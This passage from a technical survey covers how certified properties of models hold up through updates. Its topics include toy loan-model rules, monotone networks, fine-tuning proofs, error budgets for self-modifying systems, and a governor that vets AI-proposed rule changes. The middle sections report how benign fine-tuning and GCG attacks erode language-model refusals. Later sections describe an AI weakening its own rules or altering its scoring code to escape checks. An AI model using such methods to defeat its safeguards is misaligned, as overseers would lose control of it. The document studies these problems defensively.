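The first row shows why an average over states can be misleading. The retrained agent made a safe choice in 88% of the states where a mistake was possible, but the remaining states were on its usual route, so it almost always fell into a hole.

The guarantee covers only the old map. The developer would need a list of the new map's holes and a second region to guarantee safety there. On larger grids, up to 8 by 8, SafeAdapt remained perfectly safe on the old map but did slightly worse on the new one.

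One can also work out in advance where training could lead. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) uses a set of weights that contains every model a training algorithm could produce if someone replaced up to $k$ records in its dataset. The paper uses such sets to bound how well a model will do on new data. But if the bank could show that the whole set lies inside its region for rule A, it could correct any $k$ loan records and retrain without having to project the result. (The random choices in training would have to stay the same.)

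### Why rule B has no room for error

Rule B, which forbids the postcode from changing a decision, holds only when $w$ is exactly 0. At $w = 0.01$, for example, an applicant whose income and debt contribute 3.995 to the score gets a loan at postcode 1 but not at postcode 0. A similar applicant exists for every other nonzero $w$, so a certified region for rule B cannot include any value of $w$ except 0.

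The bank could reset $w$ to 0 after every update, but removing the postcode from the model's inputs is simpler. Retraining on income and debt then cannot break rule B.

Other operator-defined properties allow many more parameter values. The score never falls as income rises if the income weight $a$ is zero or positive, so monotonicity in income holds for half of all possible values of $a$. The bank can enforce it without projection by writing $a = u^2$ and training $u$ instead, because $a$ then can't be negative whatever value training gives $u$.

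### Monotonicity by construction

The same method works for neural networks. If every weight is non-negative and no neuron's output falls when its input rises, the network is monotone. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) calls this hard monotonicity. Soft monotonicity instead comes from penalizing violations on sampled inputs during training, which guarantees nothing about other inputs.

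Hard monotonicity can make a network much less expressive. A ReLU network with non-negative weights can represent only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. A credit score based on such a network couldn't rise more slowly with income at higher incomes than at lower ones.

Sartor and colleagues solve this problem by alternating ReLU with its reflection, $\text{ReLU}'(z) = -\text{ReLU}(-z)$, which is the same as $\min(0, z)$. For example, the function

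$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}'(cx - 0.5) + 1\big)$$

is 0 for low values of $x$, rises with slope $c$ and then stays at 1. A large $c$ makes it almost a step. The researchers proved that four layers of this alternating kind can pass through any finite set of points taken from a monotone function. The network can be as wide as necessary, so this doesn't mean that a small network will fit well.

Often only some inputs should have a monotone effect. *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (Nolte, Kitouni and Williams, 2023) limits how fast a network's output can change, then adds a direct connection from the chosen inputs to the output. Suppose a network $g$ can change by at most 1 when income $i$ changes by 1. Then $g + i$ never falls as income rises, because $i$ rises by at least as much as $g$ can fall. The other inputs can have any effect within the limit.

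Tan (2026), in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*, points out that many credit-scoring systems could already have such guarantees without extra work. These systems summarise a borrower's history with statistics such as the average or highest balance, and feed the statistics into decision trees that must be monotone. Each summary rises or stays the same when any balance rises, so the complete system is monotone too. Tan also built a network that learns its own summaries under the same constraint, and reports that, on entirely synthetic data, it lost little or no accuracy compared with unconstrained networks.

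Tan argues that regulated lenders need a guarantee that holds through retraining and fine-tuning, not just for a single audited model. A constraint on the architecture provides this, but only while the architecture and input preparation stay the same. For example, if a lender adds the debt-to-income ratio as an input with a positive weight, the total score can fall as income rises, because a higher income lowers the ratio. This can happen even though the weight on income is still positive.

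Constraints on weights aren't the only way to get monotonicity. Khodagholi, Karimi and Yousefi (2026), in *Certified Comparative Statics for Conservation-Law Equilibrium Layers*, study layers in which several consumers compete for a fixed amount $M$ of a resource. If $f$ is the amount left over, $x_j$ the quantity of consumer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ a rising function, then

$$M = f + \sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j(f).$$

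Adding more of consumer $k$ changes the amount left over at the rate

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_k} = -\frac{\sigma_k(f)}{1 + \sum_j x_j\,\sigma_j'(f)},$$

which is never positive. This follows from the form of the equation, so it holds at every step of training. The layer performed about as well as an ordinary network of the same size, but it suits only problems with this kind of competition.

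### Other properties that compare two runs

*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) enforces a wider range of properties, including monotonicity, global robustness and a limit on how much the output changes when a person's race changes. Its network has a large part $h$, which can be as complicated as necessary, and two small networks that compute a lower and an upper limit for each output of $h$. The architecture clips each output of $h$ to its limits, and a simple final layer $g$ then produces the answer.

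A solver then searches for two inputs that violate the property. It ignores $h$ and allows any values between the limits, which makes the search much easier. Whenever the solver finds a violation, the algorithm adjusts the small networks and $g$. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the property holds for every pair of inputs.

Francobaldi and colleagues tested global robustness on recognising the digit 0. They compared their networks with ones trained using CROWN-IBP, a method that trains a network to resist changes to each training image. The last column gives the percentage of test images that the network classified correctly and for which there is a proof that no permitted change could alter the answer.

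| Permitted change per pixel | Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | CROWN-IBP | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | SMiLE | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| 0.10 | CROWN-IBP | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| 0.10 | SMiLE | 95.9% | 90.6% |

SMiLE was less accurate than CROWN-IBP, but it classified and certified 1,000 images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP took 11.2 seconds. CROWN-IBP needs a new calculation for every image, whereas SMiLE only checks whether the score is far enough from the decision threshold.

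Retraining the whole SMiLE network invalidates the proof. But the proof never uses $h$, so it should still hold if a developer freezes the small networks and the final layer and retrains only $h$. The experiments don't include such updates. If the limits are too narrow for the new task, clipping will prevent $h$ from learning much.

### Proving that an update was small or simple

Sometimes the person who updates a model isn't the person who has to trust it. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Integrity*, propose zero-knowledge proofs that the difference between a public commitment to the old model and one to the new model has a permitted form. The proofs cover three kinds of limit:

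- Size: the square root of the sum of the squared changes is at most $\epsilon$.
- Rank: the change to a weight matrix is a sum of at most $r$ simple patterns, each the product of a column and a row. A popular fine-tuning method called LoRA produces changes of this kind.
- Sparsity: at most $k$ weights have changed.

The prototype took about 6.2 minutes to produce a 1.7 MB proof for a rank-8 LoRA fine-tune of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Checking the proof took 10.5 milliseconds. Sending all the weight changes would have required 216 MB and revealed them to the verifier.

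The size test seems to have a flaw. It multiplies each weight change by a random $+1$ or $-1$, adds the results and checks that the total is below a threshold. It does this 40 times. With the stated settings, the threshold formula gives about $4.4\epsilon$. If only one weight changes, the total is always plus or minus that change, so a change of $4\epsilon$ would always pass, although it is four times the permitted size. In the experiments, the test rejected 498 of 500 updates of size $1.5\epsilon$, which is hard to reconcile with that threshold. Checking the average of the squared totals would be more reliable, because its expected value is the square of the update's size.

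Even a sound proof of this kind limits only the weights. Shang and colleagues stress that it doesn't establish how the model behaves and recommend combining it with tests of behaviour. In the loan model, even the strictest sparsity limit doesn't protect rule A, because changing only the income weight, from 1.8 to 3, breaks it. A rank limit excludes nothing, because the loan weights form a single row and any change to them has rank at most 1. A size limit can protect the rule. The nearest point on the line $2a + w = 4$ is about 0.045 away from version 2, so any update to $a$ and $w$ of size at most 0.04 preserves rule A. In general, a proof about an update's size guarantees behaviour only if someone has also certified a region containing the weights that result from every update of that size.

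### Updates that leave the released file unchanged

Models are often released in a compressed form that stores each weight with four bits, so each stored value stands for a small interval of possible weights, called a cell. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes such models by moving each weight only within its cell. Rounding the updated weights with the original settings therefore gives back exactly the released file, and deleting the separately stored update restores the released model.

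Their method writes each weight as

$$\hat{w} + M\tanh(z),$$

where $\hat{w}$ is the released value, $M$ is a limit that keeps the weight inside its cell, and training sets $z$. Since $\tanh(z)$ always lies between −1 and 1, no training step can take the weight out of its cell. On published versions of the Qwen3 and Gemma models, the updated models could recall 83% to 99% of a set of new facts. In a sequence of six updates to a model with 8 billion parameters, rounding returned the correct value for all 6.9 billion restricted weights every time. The sequence included planned releases of a new file after every second update, which gave the weights new cells to move in. When the researchers left these out in two runs with a smaller model, one weight in 1.4 billion escaped its cell at the sixth update, apparently because of limited numerical precision.

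An update can change a model's behaviour even if it preserves the released file. Liu and colleagues state that the tests of the released model don't carry over to the updated one. In one series of updates, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 8.2 percentage points after the first update, even though rounding the updated model still returned the released file.

The loan model can fail in the same way. Suppose the bank publishes the weights of version 2 rounded to one decimal place, as 1.8 and 0.3. An update to $a = 1.84$ and $w = 0.34$ rounds to the same two numbers but breaks rule A, because an applicant at postcode 1 with income 1.995 and no debt now scores 4.01 and gets a loan. To guarantee rule A for every such update, the bank would have to prove it for the whole box of weights that round to the published values. That proof would fail here, because $2a + w$ is almost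 4.05 at the corner of the box where both weights are largest.

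## Do safety properties of language models survive fine-tuning?

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on robbing a bank. No one has an exact definition of a harmful request, and certified weight regions don't yet cover whole language models, so developers test refusals instead of proving them. They send the model a list $H$ of harmful requests and calculate the attack success rate:

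$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of requests in } H \text{ that get an unsafe answer}}{|H|}.$$

An output predicate classifies each answer as unsafe or not, and another language model usually makes that judgment. The score is the fraction of answers in a sample that are judged unsafe.

*Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with two of 288 harmful requests (0.7%). If these were a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive, we could be 95% confident that its true compliance rate is at most about 2.2%. But researchers compile these lists by hand, and attackers search for requests that work. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a medical version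 of Llama 2 complied with none of 100 plain requests, but GCG, an attack that searches for a string of characters to add to the request, succeeded against it 31% of the time.

The choice of requests and judge can change whether an update seems to improve or harm safety. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on school maths problems. It then scored as safer on one list of requests and less safe on another. They also trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it began answering many requests with a single letter. The judge labelled many of these meaningless answers unsafe, so the measured rate of unsafe answers rose from 27% to 49%.

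A score therefore certifies little more than that a particular version of a model, with particular settings, gave answers that a particular judge accepted on a particular list of prompts. That a model will still refuse harmful requests after customers fine-tune it is an operator-defined property, with fine-tuning as the operator. Testing this requires fine-tuning the model many times.

### How much do refusals weaken?

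Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the training data contain nothing harmful. According to *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), Fraser and colleagues replicated this on another family of models. Fine-tuning on harmful examples generally does more damage.

Cao and colleagues made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five benign datasets. In 84 of these versions, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. The table shows some of the results, all from low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) except those in the last row.

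| Model | Compliance before | Versions with a rise of 10 points or more | Compliance in those versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34–59% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46–92% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18–24% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 12–48% |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13–22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights trained | 0.7% | 9 of 9 | 54–84% |

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions with helpful answers, weakened refusals in all 21 LoRA versions of the seven main models, by a median of 22 points. Maths problems and medical exam questions usually changed compliance by only a few points, although maths raised it by 23 to 35 points in OLMo-2-13B. Even three runs that differed only in their random seed typically ended 5 points apart, and in one case 26 points apart.

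Fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples can make a language model much less safe. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and its attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, the same examples lowered the rate from 6.2% to 2.4%, but 5,000 examples raised it to 44.8%.

Studies disagree about whether fine-tuning on GSM8K, a dataset of maths problems, makes a model less safe. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B still refused almost all harmful requests afterwards, while *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to the same model's safety. The two studies used different training and test procedures, so whether a model is safe to fine-tune on maths doesn't depend on the model alone.

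Fine-tuning doesn't always make a model less safe. In experiments by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, harmfulness generally rose during the first one or two passes through the data and then fell. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as harmful as they started, and a smaller Qwen model went from 27% unsafe answers to 8.5% after fine-tuning on maths problems. The researchers don't know why harmfulness fell.

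### Do earlier scores predict later ones?

Guo and colleagues also gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training before fine-tuning it on the 100 Alpaca examples. One version received 256 safety examples and another about 10,000, and both then had an attack success rate of 0%. After fine-tuning on the Alpaca examples, the rate was 85.7% for the first version and 59.6% for the second. The two versions therefore had the same rate before fine-tuning but differed by 26 points afterward, and the first ended worse than the model without extra safety training.

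Models that comply with requests equally often before fine-tuning can differ afterward. In tests by Cao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B both complied with 0.7% of requests before fine-tuning. Where LoRA fine-tuning weakened refusals, compliance rose to between 34% and 59% for Llama but only 11% to 22% for Qwen.

Unlike a proved bound on an output, a refusal rate gives no margin that shows how large an update is safe. A model can refuse all 288 requests and still answer many of them after a small change to its weights.

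### What changes inside the model?

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning makes the model forget which requests are harmful. Cao and colleagues tested this with probes, which are linear classifiers that take a model's internal state as input. They trained the probes to separate harmful from harmless requests in each original model, then applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. They used the state at the end of the request and at the end of the fixed text that follows it and prompts the model to start answering.

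The probes' separation at the end of the request was 97% to 113% of its original value in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. Just before the answer, the median was 38% of the original value in versions with weakened refusals and 87% in the others. Separation just before the answer was lower in versions whose compliance had risen more.

So the information about harmfulness was still in the model, but it had less influence on how the answer began. This is often called a change in routing. *DataShield* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B, where benign fine-tuning barely changed a measure of perceived harmfulness but considerably increased a measure of compliance.

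Cao and colleagues make no causal claim, because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. Their probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly partly because the two kinds came from different sources. On requests from other collections, in model versions with weakened refusals, the probes kept a median of 84% of their separation when applied at the end of the request and 46% when applied just before the answer.

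Guo and colleagues tried to establish causation by copying internal states between models. Copying the final layer's state from the safe model into the fine-tuned one recovered 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusal words over compliant ones. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model computes its next word directly from the final state, so copying that state would transfer most of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. Copying states from earlier layers had less effect, which is more informative because it suggests that changes in the later layers matter.

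Repair experiments also support the routing explanation. After training on 100 benign examples, only ten safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%, and 50 did the same after training on 5,000. Ten examples seem unlikely to teach a model from scratch what counts as harmful. Guo and colleagues also found that starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced one model's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. This is weaker evidence, because such an opening might make a model refuse harmless requests too.

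### Why does harmless training affect refusals?

Routing describes what changes in the model, but not why training on recipes or homework would change it. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training on purely benign data was almost exactly neutral towards safety. This counts against the simplest explanation, which would have been that the new task and safety pull the weights in opposite directions. The cosine similarity between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they are opposed, was 0.02 for purely benign data and −0.16 for purely harmful data.

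Guo and colleagues selected the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety. With one selection method, fine-tuning on these examples still raised the attack success rate to 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for random examples. Conflict with safety therefore makes the damage worse, but fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety without it.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, propose that training starts in a harmless direction and then curves into a harmful one. Suppose refusals depend on a weight $s$ but not on a weight $u$, and both start at 0. If the fine-tuning loss is $-u - us$, gradient descent moves the weights at the rates

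$$\frac{du}{dt} = 1 + s, \qquad \frac{ds}{dt} = u.$$

At first $u = 0$, so $s$ doesn't move, and someone who checked only the first step would conclude that the training was safe. But $u$ soon grows roughly like $t$, so $s$ grows like $t^2/2$. If the damage to refusals is $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, where $\lambda$ measures how sensitive they are to $s$, then it grows like

$$\tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac{t^2}{2}\right)^2 = \tfrac18\lambda t^4.$$

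Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16.

Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this for early training. They assume that safety depends strongly on only a few directions in weight space, that the first updates nearly avoid those directions, and that the curvature of the fine-tuning loss turns later updates towards them.

Their experiments support the first condition but didn't measure the third, which would have taken too much computation. They measured how much each finished update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, the overlap was larger for most of the datasets that did the most damage, but with LoRA they found no clear relationship. A finished update also doesn't show whether training entered those directions immediately or curved into them later. The curvature explanation is therefore plausible but largely untested.

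This explanation is compatible with the routing explanation, because it describes how the weights move, and the routing explanation describes which computation changes as a result. Guo and colleagues found some evidence for a connection. After fine-tuning on 100 benign examples, refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to changes in part of the final layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive.

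A third explanation is that the weights responsible for safety also serve other functions, so fine-tuning can't avoid changing them. Ponkshe and colleagues argued in 2025 that the directions responsible for safety aren't linearly distinct from others. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) describes experiments that copied weights from safety-trained models into versions without safety training. Copying the MLP layers, which process each token separately, recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal behaviour as copying the attention layers, which combine information across tokens. Refusals are therefore somewhat localised. But copying more of the MLP layers didn't always produce more refusals, so a developer can't treat the layers as independent parts and simply freeze them.

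### Preserving refusals during training

SafeGrad, the method that Yi and colleagues developed, computes two gradients at each step, $g$ for the user's task and $g_s$ for safety. If they conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot g_s}{\|g_s\|^2}\,g_s.$$

The method then adds the safety gradient, which pulls the model's answers to harmful requests back towards those of the original model. When 5% to 25% of the training data were harmful, the average rate of unsafe answers was 4.0%, compared with 49.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, and accuracy on the task was almost the same. But on purely benign data the two gradients hardly conflict, so the projection would remove little, and any protection would have to come mainly from the added safety gradient.

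Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, argue that limiting either weights or internal activations alone isn't enough. Their method starts by recording the inputs $X$ to a layer while the original model refuses harmful requests. It then restricts the weight change $\Delta W$ so that

$$(W + \Delta W)X \approx WX.$$

A separate penalty discourages changes to internal features associated with refusal. On three ordinary tasks, the average rate of unsafe answers was 9.8% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 66.0% after unrestricted fine-tuning. For Mistral-7B, it was 24.2%, compared with 64.5%. Protection weakened considerably at high learning rates.

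The equation holds only approximately and only for the recorded inputs, so it isn't a guarantee. Even if it were exact, it wouldn't cover a harmful request that produced different inputs to the layer.

Preserving safety can also make a model worse at its task. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, an existing method that projects weight changes onto directions associated with safety training. For the larger Llama model trained on maths, the safest setting reduced unsafe answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but also reduced accuracy from 68% to 50%. Another setting reduced unsafe answers to 3.2% with almost no loss of accuracy. For the larger Qwen model trained on science questions, both settings they reported made the model less accurate and less safe.

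### Restoring refusals afterwards

Chhabra and colleagues repair a model without retraining it. They calculate a refusal direction $r$ from the difference between the original model's average internal states on harmful and harmless requests. They then edit the fine-tuned model's weights so that a layer's output $h$ becomes

$$h + \alpha\,(r^\top \Pi h)\,r.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit, and $\Pi$ keeps only the part of $h$ that is typical of harmful requests. The edit should therefore have a large effect on harmful requests and little on others. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair. The second column is for attacks that change how the model samples words.

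| Fine-tuned model | GCG attack | Changed sampling | Harmful requests in its own field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, finance | 66% → 1% | 49.2% → 16.0% | 71.8% → 7.0% |
| Gemma 2, medicine | 36% → 0% | 9.4% → 5.6% | 20.0% → 5.4% |
| Llama 2, medicine | 31% → 6% | 18.4% → 9.6% | 28.8% → 11.6% |
| Llama 2, law | 66% → 43% | 29.6% → 23.2% | 17.0% → 6.5% |
| Llama 2, finance | 62% → 47% | 29.0% → 29.0% | 8.5% → 7.1% |

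The finance version of Llama 2 improved little on these tests, and GCG still succeeded almost half the time. Refusals of harmless requests rose by at most 1.3 percentage points in any of the models. The formula for the edited output is exact, but it describes only how far the edit moves a layer's output, so Chhabra and colleagues had to test whether the model then refuses. They expect that sufficiently adaptive attacks could get around the repair.

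Probes might help a developer decide which fine-tuned versions need repair. A probe reads the model's internal state just before the answer, which takes one pass through the model per request and requires no generated text or judge. Cao and colleagues found that probes rank versions of the same model fairly well by how much their refusals weakened, but don't work for comparing different models. Qwen3-32B, for example, kept more separation than some Gemma versions even though its refusals had weakened more.

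A probe at the end of the request could instead serve as a monitor, since its readings largely survive fine-tuning. But even in the original models, this probe caught only 27% to 51% of harmful requests from unfamiliar collections.

### Compression, merging and repeated fine-tuning

There is less evidence about other kinds of updates. *Silent Alarm* (2026) summarises earlier work as showing that quantisation usually makes models less safe. But the effect on refusals isn't monotonic. Compression can strengthen them, and moderate 4-bit compression sometimes does less harm than coarser compression. A developer therefore can't test only the most compressed version and assume the others are at least as safe.

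Merging combines the weights of several models into one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that merging can reverse safety losses from fine-tuning, but recommends testing the merged model for new vulnerabilities. Merging can also make a model refuse more harmless requests. Such refusals rose by 11 to 19 percentage points when Chhabra and colleagues tried SafeMERGE, which selectively merges layers to restore safety.

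The order of successive fine-tunings seems to affect safety. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* cites an earlier experiment in which task training harmed safety more when it came after safety training than when it came before. This suggests that developers should repeat safety training after an update instead of relying on earlier training. *SafeAnchor* (2026) points out that existing defences were designed for a single adaptation and don't address damage that accumulates over several. If a bank fine-tunes its chatbot every month, a good safety result after the first update is weak evidence that the chatbot will still be safe after the twelfth.

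## How can certification hold through many updates and a changing specification?

Suppose the bank tests its loan model before every monthly release, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a bad version. If 20 releases in a row are bad and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

If only five of the 20 versions are bad, the chance is still about 23%. The bank doesn't know in advance how many releases will be bad, so a guarantee for the whole series has to cover the worst case.

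### An error budget

The usual solution is to divide the 5% among the releases. If release $j$ gets the error level

$$\alpha_j = \frac{0.05}{j(j+1)},$$

the first release gets 2.5%, the second 0.83% and the twentieth about 0.012%. Since $\frac{1}{j(j+1)} = \frac{1}{j} - \frac{1}{j+1}$, all but the first term cancel, and the levels add up to 0.05 even if the releases never end. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their chances, so the bank has at most a 5% chance of ever releasing a bad version. This holds whether or not the errors are independent.

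Stricter tests need more data. Suppose a good version handles at least 90% of cases correctly, and the bank releases a version only if it handles at least 92% of a test sample correctly. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the average of $n$ independent results exceeds the true rate by 0.02 or more is at most $e^{-2n(0.02)^2}$. Setting this equal to $\alpha_j$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(1/\alpha_j)}{2(0.02)^2}.$$

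Release 1 therefore needs about 4,600 samples and release 20 about 11,300. The number grows slowly after that, reaching about 21,000 at release 1,000. If the bank knows it will make exactly 20 releases, it can instead give each one a level of 0.25% and use about 7,500 samples every time.

### Tests that allow repeated checking

The calculation assumes that the bank fixes the sample size in advance. Testers often prefer to check results as they arrive and stop once the system passes, but this gives a system that falls short of the requirement many chances to pass by luck. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* simulated a system with a true success rate of 89.9% when the required rate was 90%. An ordinary test, repeated as results came in, passed the system in 190 of 1,000 runs. Tests that corrected for the repeated checks never passed it.

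An anytime-valid test keeps its error guarantee however often the tester looks and whenever the tester stops. One way to build such a test is with imaginary bets. The tester starts with 1 unit of money, runs the old and new versions on the same case, and bets half the current money on the new version. The money grows by half if only the new version is right, halves if only the old version is right, and otherwise stays the same. After $n$ cases the tester has

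$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 + \lambda X_i),$$

where $\lambda = 0.5$ is the fraction bet and $X_i$ is 1, −1 or 0.

If the new version is no better than the old one, the bets make no money on average. The chance of ever reaching 40 units is then at most 1 in 40, because otherwise a tester who stopped at 40 would have, on average, more than the 1 unit they started with. In a test at level $\alpha$, the tester can therefore accept the new version as soon as they have $1/\alpha$ units. Ten wins in a row are enough at release 1, but at release 20 the tester needs 8,400 units, which takes 23 wins in a row.

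### Systems that modify themselves

A system that rewrites itself may propose changes indefinitely, each based on earlier results. In 2003 Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is useful. Such proofs are hard to get for learned systems, so *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget for the system's whole lifetime.

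Before each test, their system fixes the candidate, the current version and the scoring rule, and permanently reserves that test's share of the budget. Failed and interrupted tests also use up their share, and restarting the program doesn't reset the budget. The chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is then at most 5%, or whatever total the user chose. The guarantee also requires that the system can't alter the scoring code, the test data or the record of the budget. A change to any of these needs a separate argument.

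One simulation had 2,000 runs of 40 proposals each. In 76.5% of the runs, a quick check on eight samples accepted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. The budgeted test never did, but it used about nine times as many comparisons as the quick check. An ordinary 5% test for each proposal also made no errors and used slightly fewer comparisons than the budgeted test, so the simulation is better evidence for careful testing than for the budget.

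Wu and colleagues also trained an image classifier that could adopt changes to its own training. They compared each candidate with the current version on 25,000 randomly drawn images. Only the first candidate was right on 3,941 images, and only the current version was right on 954, so the system adopted the candidate. In the second comparison, only the candidate was right on 401 images and only the current version was right on 405, so the system kept the current version.

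A strict test can also reject real improvements. Wu and colleagues considered a change that wins 55% of comparisons and loses 45%, and calculated that one of their betting tests, limited to 512 comparisons, would accept it 28.7% of the time at the 5% level but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth test. They also show that if there is a fixed limit on how strongly the evidence from any one test can favour a candidate, the expected total number of changes adopted is finite. To keep improving, a system therefore has to collect more evidence as it goes.

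The time needed for certification also depends on what counts as one observation. For rule B, which forbids the postcode from changing a decision, the bank makes one observation by scoring the same application at two postcodes. For a property of a training procedure, one observation takes at least one new training run. Wu and colleagues' 25,000 image comparisons took 31 seconds, while each 20-epoch training run took about 23 minutes. If each of the 4,600 samples for a first release were a training run of that length, collecting them would take about 75 days.

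### Limiting the share of bad updates

In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) argue that trying to avoid every bad update makes a system too cautious. Their method, TRUST, instead limits the expected share of adopted updates that are bad. Each adoption increases the error level available for later tests, so a system that finds many good updates can test new ones less strictly.

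TRUST was tested on AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory and workflows. Of two gates based on the Statistical Gödel Machine, one never adopted an update and the other adopted three in 30 runs of 30 rounds each. They probably adopted so few largely because each validation set had only 200 examples. At that size, an update must show a gain of more than 19 percentage points to pass a Hoeffding test at the 2.5% level.

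On average, 2.8% of the updates that TRUST adopted were not improvements, compared with 45.6% for a rule that adopted any update that scored higher. The agents' final performance differed much less, with average gains of 24.8 percentage points under TRUST and 23.6 under the simpler rule.

TRUST's guarantee is weaker than these results might suggest. In the experiments, an update counted as bad only if it lowered performance by at least 10 points, and the guarantee allowed up to 30% of adopted updates to be bad on average. Ten updates that each lowered performance by 2 points would lower it by 20 in total, though none would count as bad. This gradual decline is called bio-creep. Wu and colleagues credit Feng and colleagues with studying it in medical prediction models in 2021. Testing each candidate against the original version as well as the current one would limit the total loss.

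Limiting the share of bad updates seems reasonable for performance, because a later update can recover what an earlier one lost. It is less suitable for rule A, which forbids loans to anyone with an income below 2. One bad release can break that rule for thousands of applicants, however many good releases came before.

### When the agent produces its own evidence

The tests so far assume that the cases represent the conditions the system will face. An agent that edits itself can change those conditions, because its behaviour affects which situations it meets. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) presents SEA, an architecture for this problem. SEA keeps the base language model fixed and allows changes only to the surrounding prompts, tools and limits and to a small component that chooses among strategy instructions. It records each round's decision and how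 much of the error budget the round used.

To test an edit to the prompts or limits, SEA runs the old and new versions on the same tasks with the same random seeds. It calculates a lower bound on the improvement and subtracts a correction for how much the edit may have changed the agent's situation. If the result is too low, SEA keeps the old version. Calculating the correction requires knowing or assuming a bound on how strongly the agent's behaviour affects its situation.

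Sengupta doesn't prove that the combined system is safe and calls this an open question. On 52 programming tasks, SEA raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one base model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. Sengupta left the test for edits out of these runs because it took too long, so the results don't show how well the test works.

### Revising the specification

Sometimes the specification has to change as well. A hospital might require that a nurse respond to a low-oxygen alarm within a certain time in at least 90% of cases. If the hospital changes its sensors or staffing, repeated violations could mean that the rule no longer fits or that care has become worse, and a monitor can't distinguish the two. An AI model allowed to rewrite the rule freely could end the violations by weakening it.

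In *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, an AI model only proposes revisions, and a separate program called the governor decides whether to adopt them. The governor evaluates each case under the version in force when the case arose. Suppose a bank promises to answer applications within 30 days, then shortens the limit to 20 days when one application is 25 days old. The bank still has five days to answer that application. If the new limit applied, the application would already be late, so whether the bank had kept its promise would depend on when it revised the rule.

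The designers also choose parts of the rule that no revision can change. A rule has a trigger, such as an alarm, and a required response:

$$\text{trigger} = \text{protected} \lor \text{adjustable}, \qquad \text{response} = \text{protected} \land \text{adjustable}.$$

Every revision still applies to the protected triggers because of the "or", and still requires the protected response because of the "and". The required success rate and the time window must stay within limits that the designers set.

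This guarantees that the rule covers the protected cases but not that the responses in those cases succeed. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alarms are protected because they require urgent treatment. If the response fails for all 50 and succeeds for the other 950, the success rate is 95%. With a sample size fixed in advance, a Hoeffding test at the 2.5% level gives a lower bound of 90.7%, so the rule passes the 90% requirement even though the response failed in every urgent case.

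The governor therefore requires separate lower bounds for all cases and for the protected ones. Collecting enough protected cases can take a long time. With the paper's bound, meeting a 90% requirement takes 928 protected cases even if none fail. If 1% of alarms are protected, the hospital has to observe about 92,800 alarms on average to get that many.

The experiments used simulated data and an AI proposer that never saw the success rate for protected cases. In the first set of simulations, every protected response failed and every other response succeeded:

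| Protected share | Revisions adopted with the overall test only | Revisions adopted with both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
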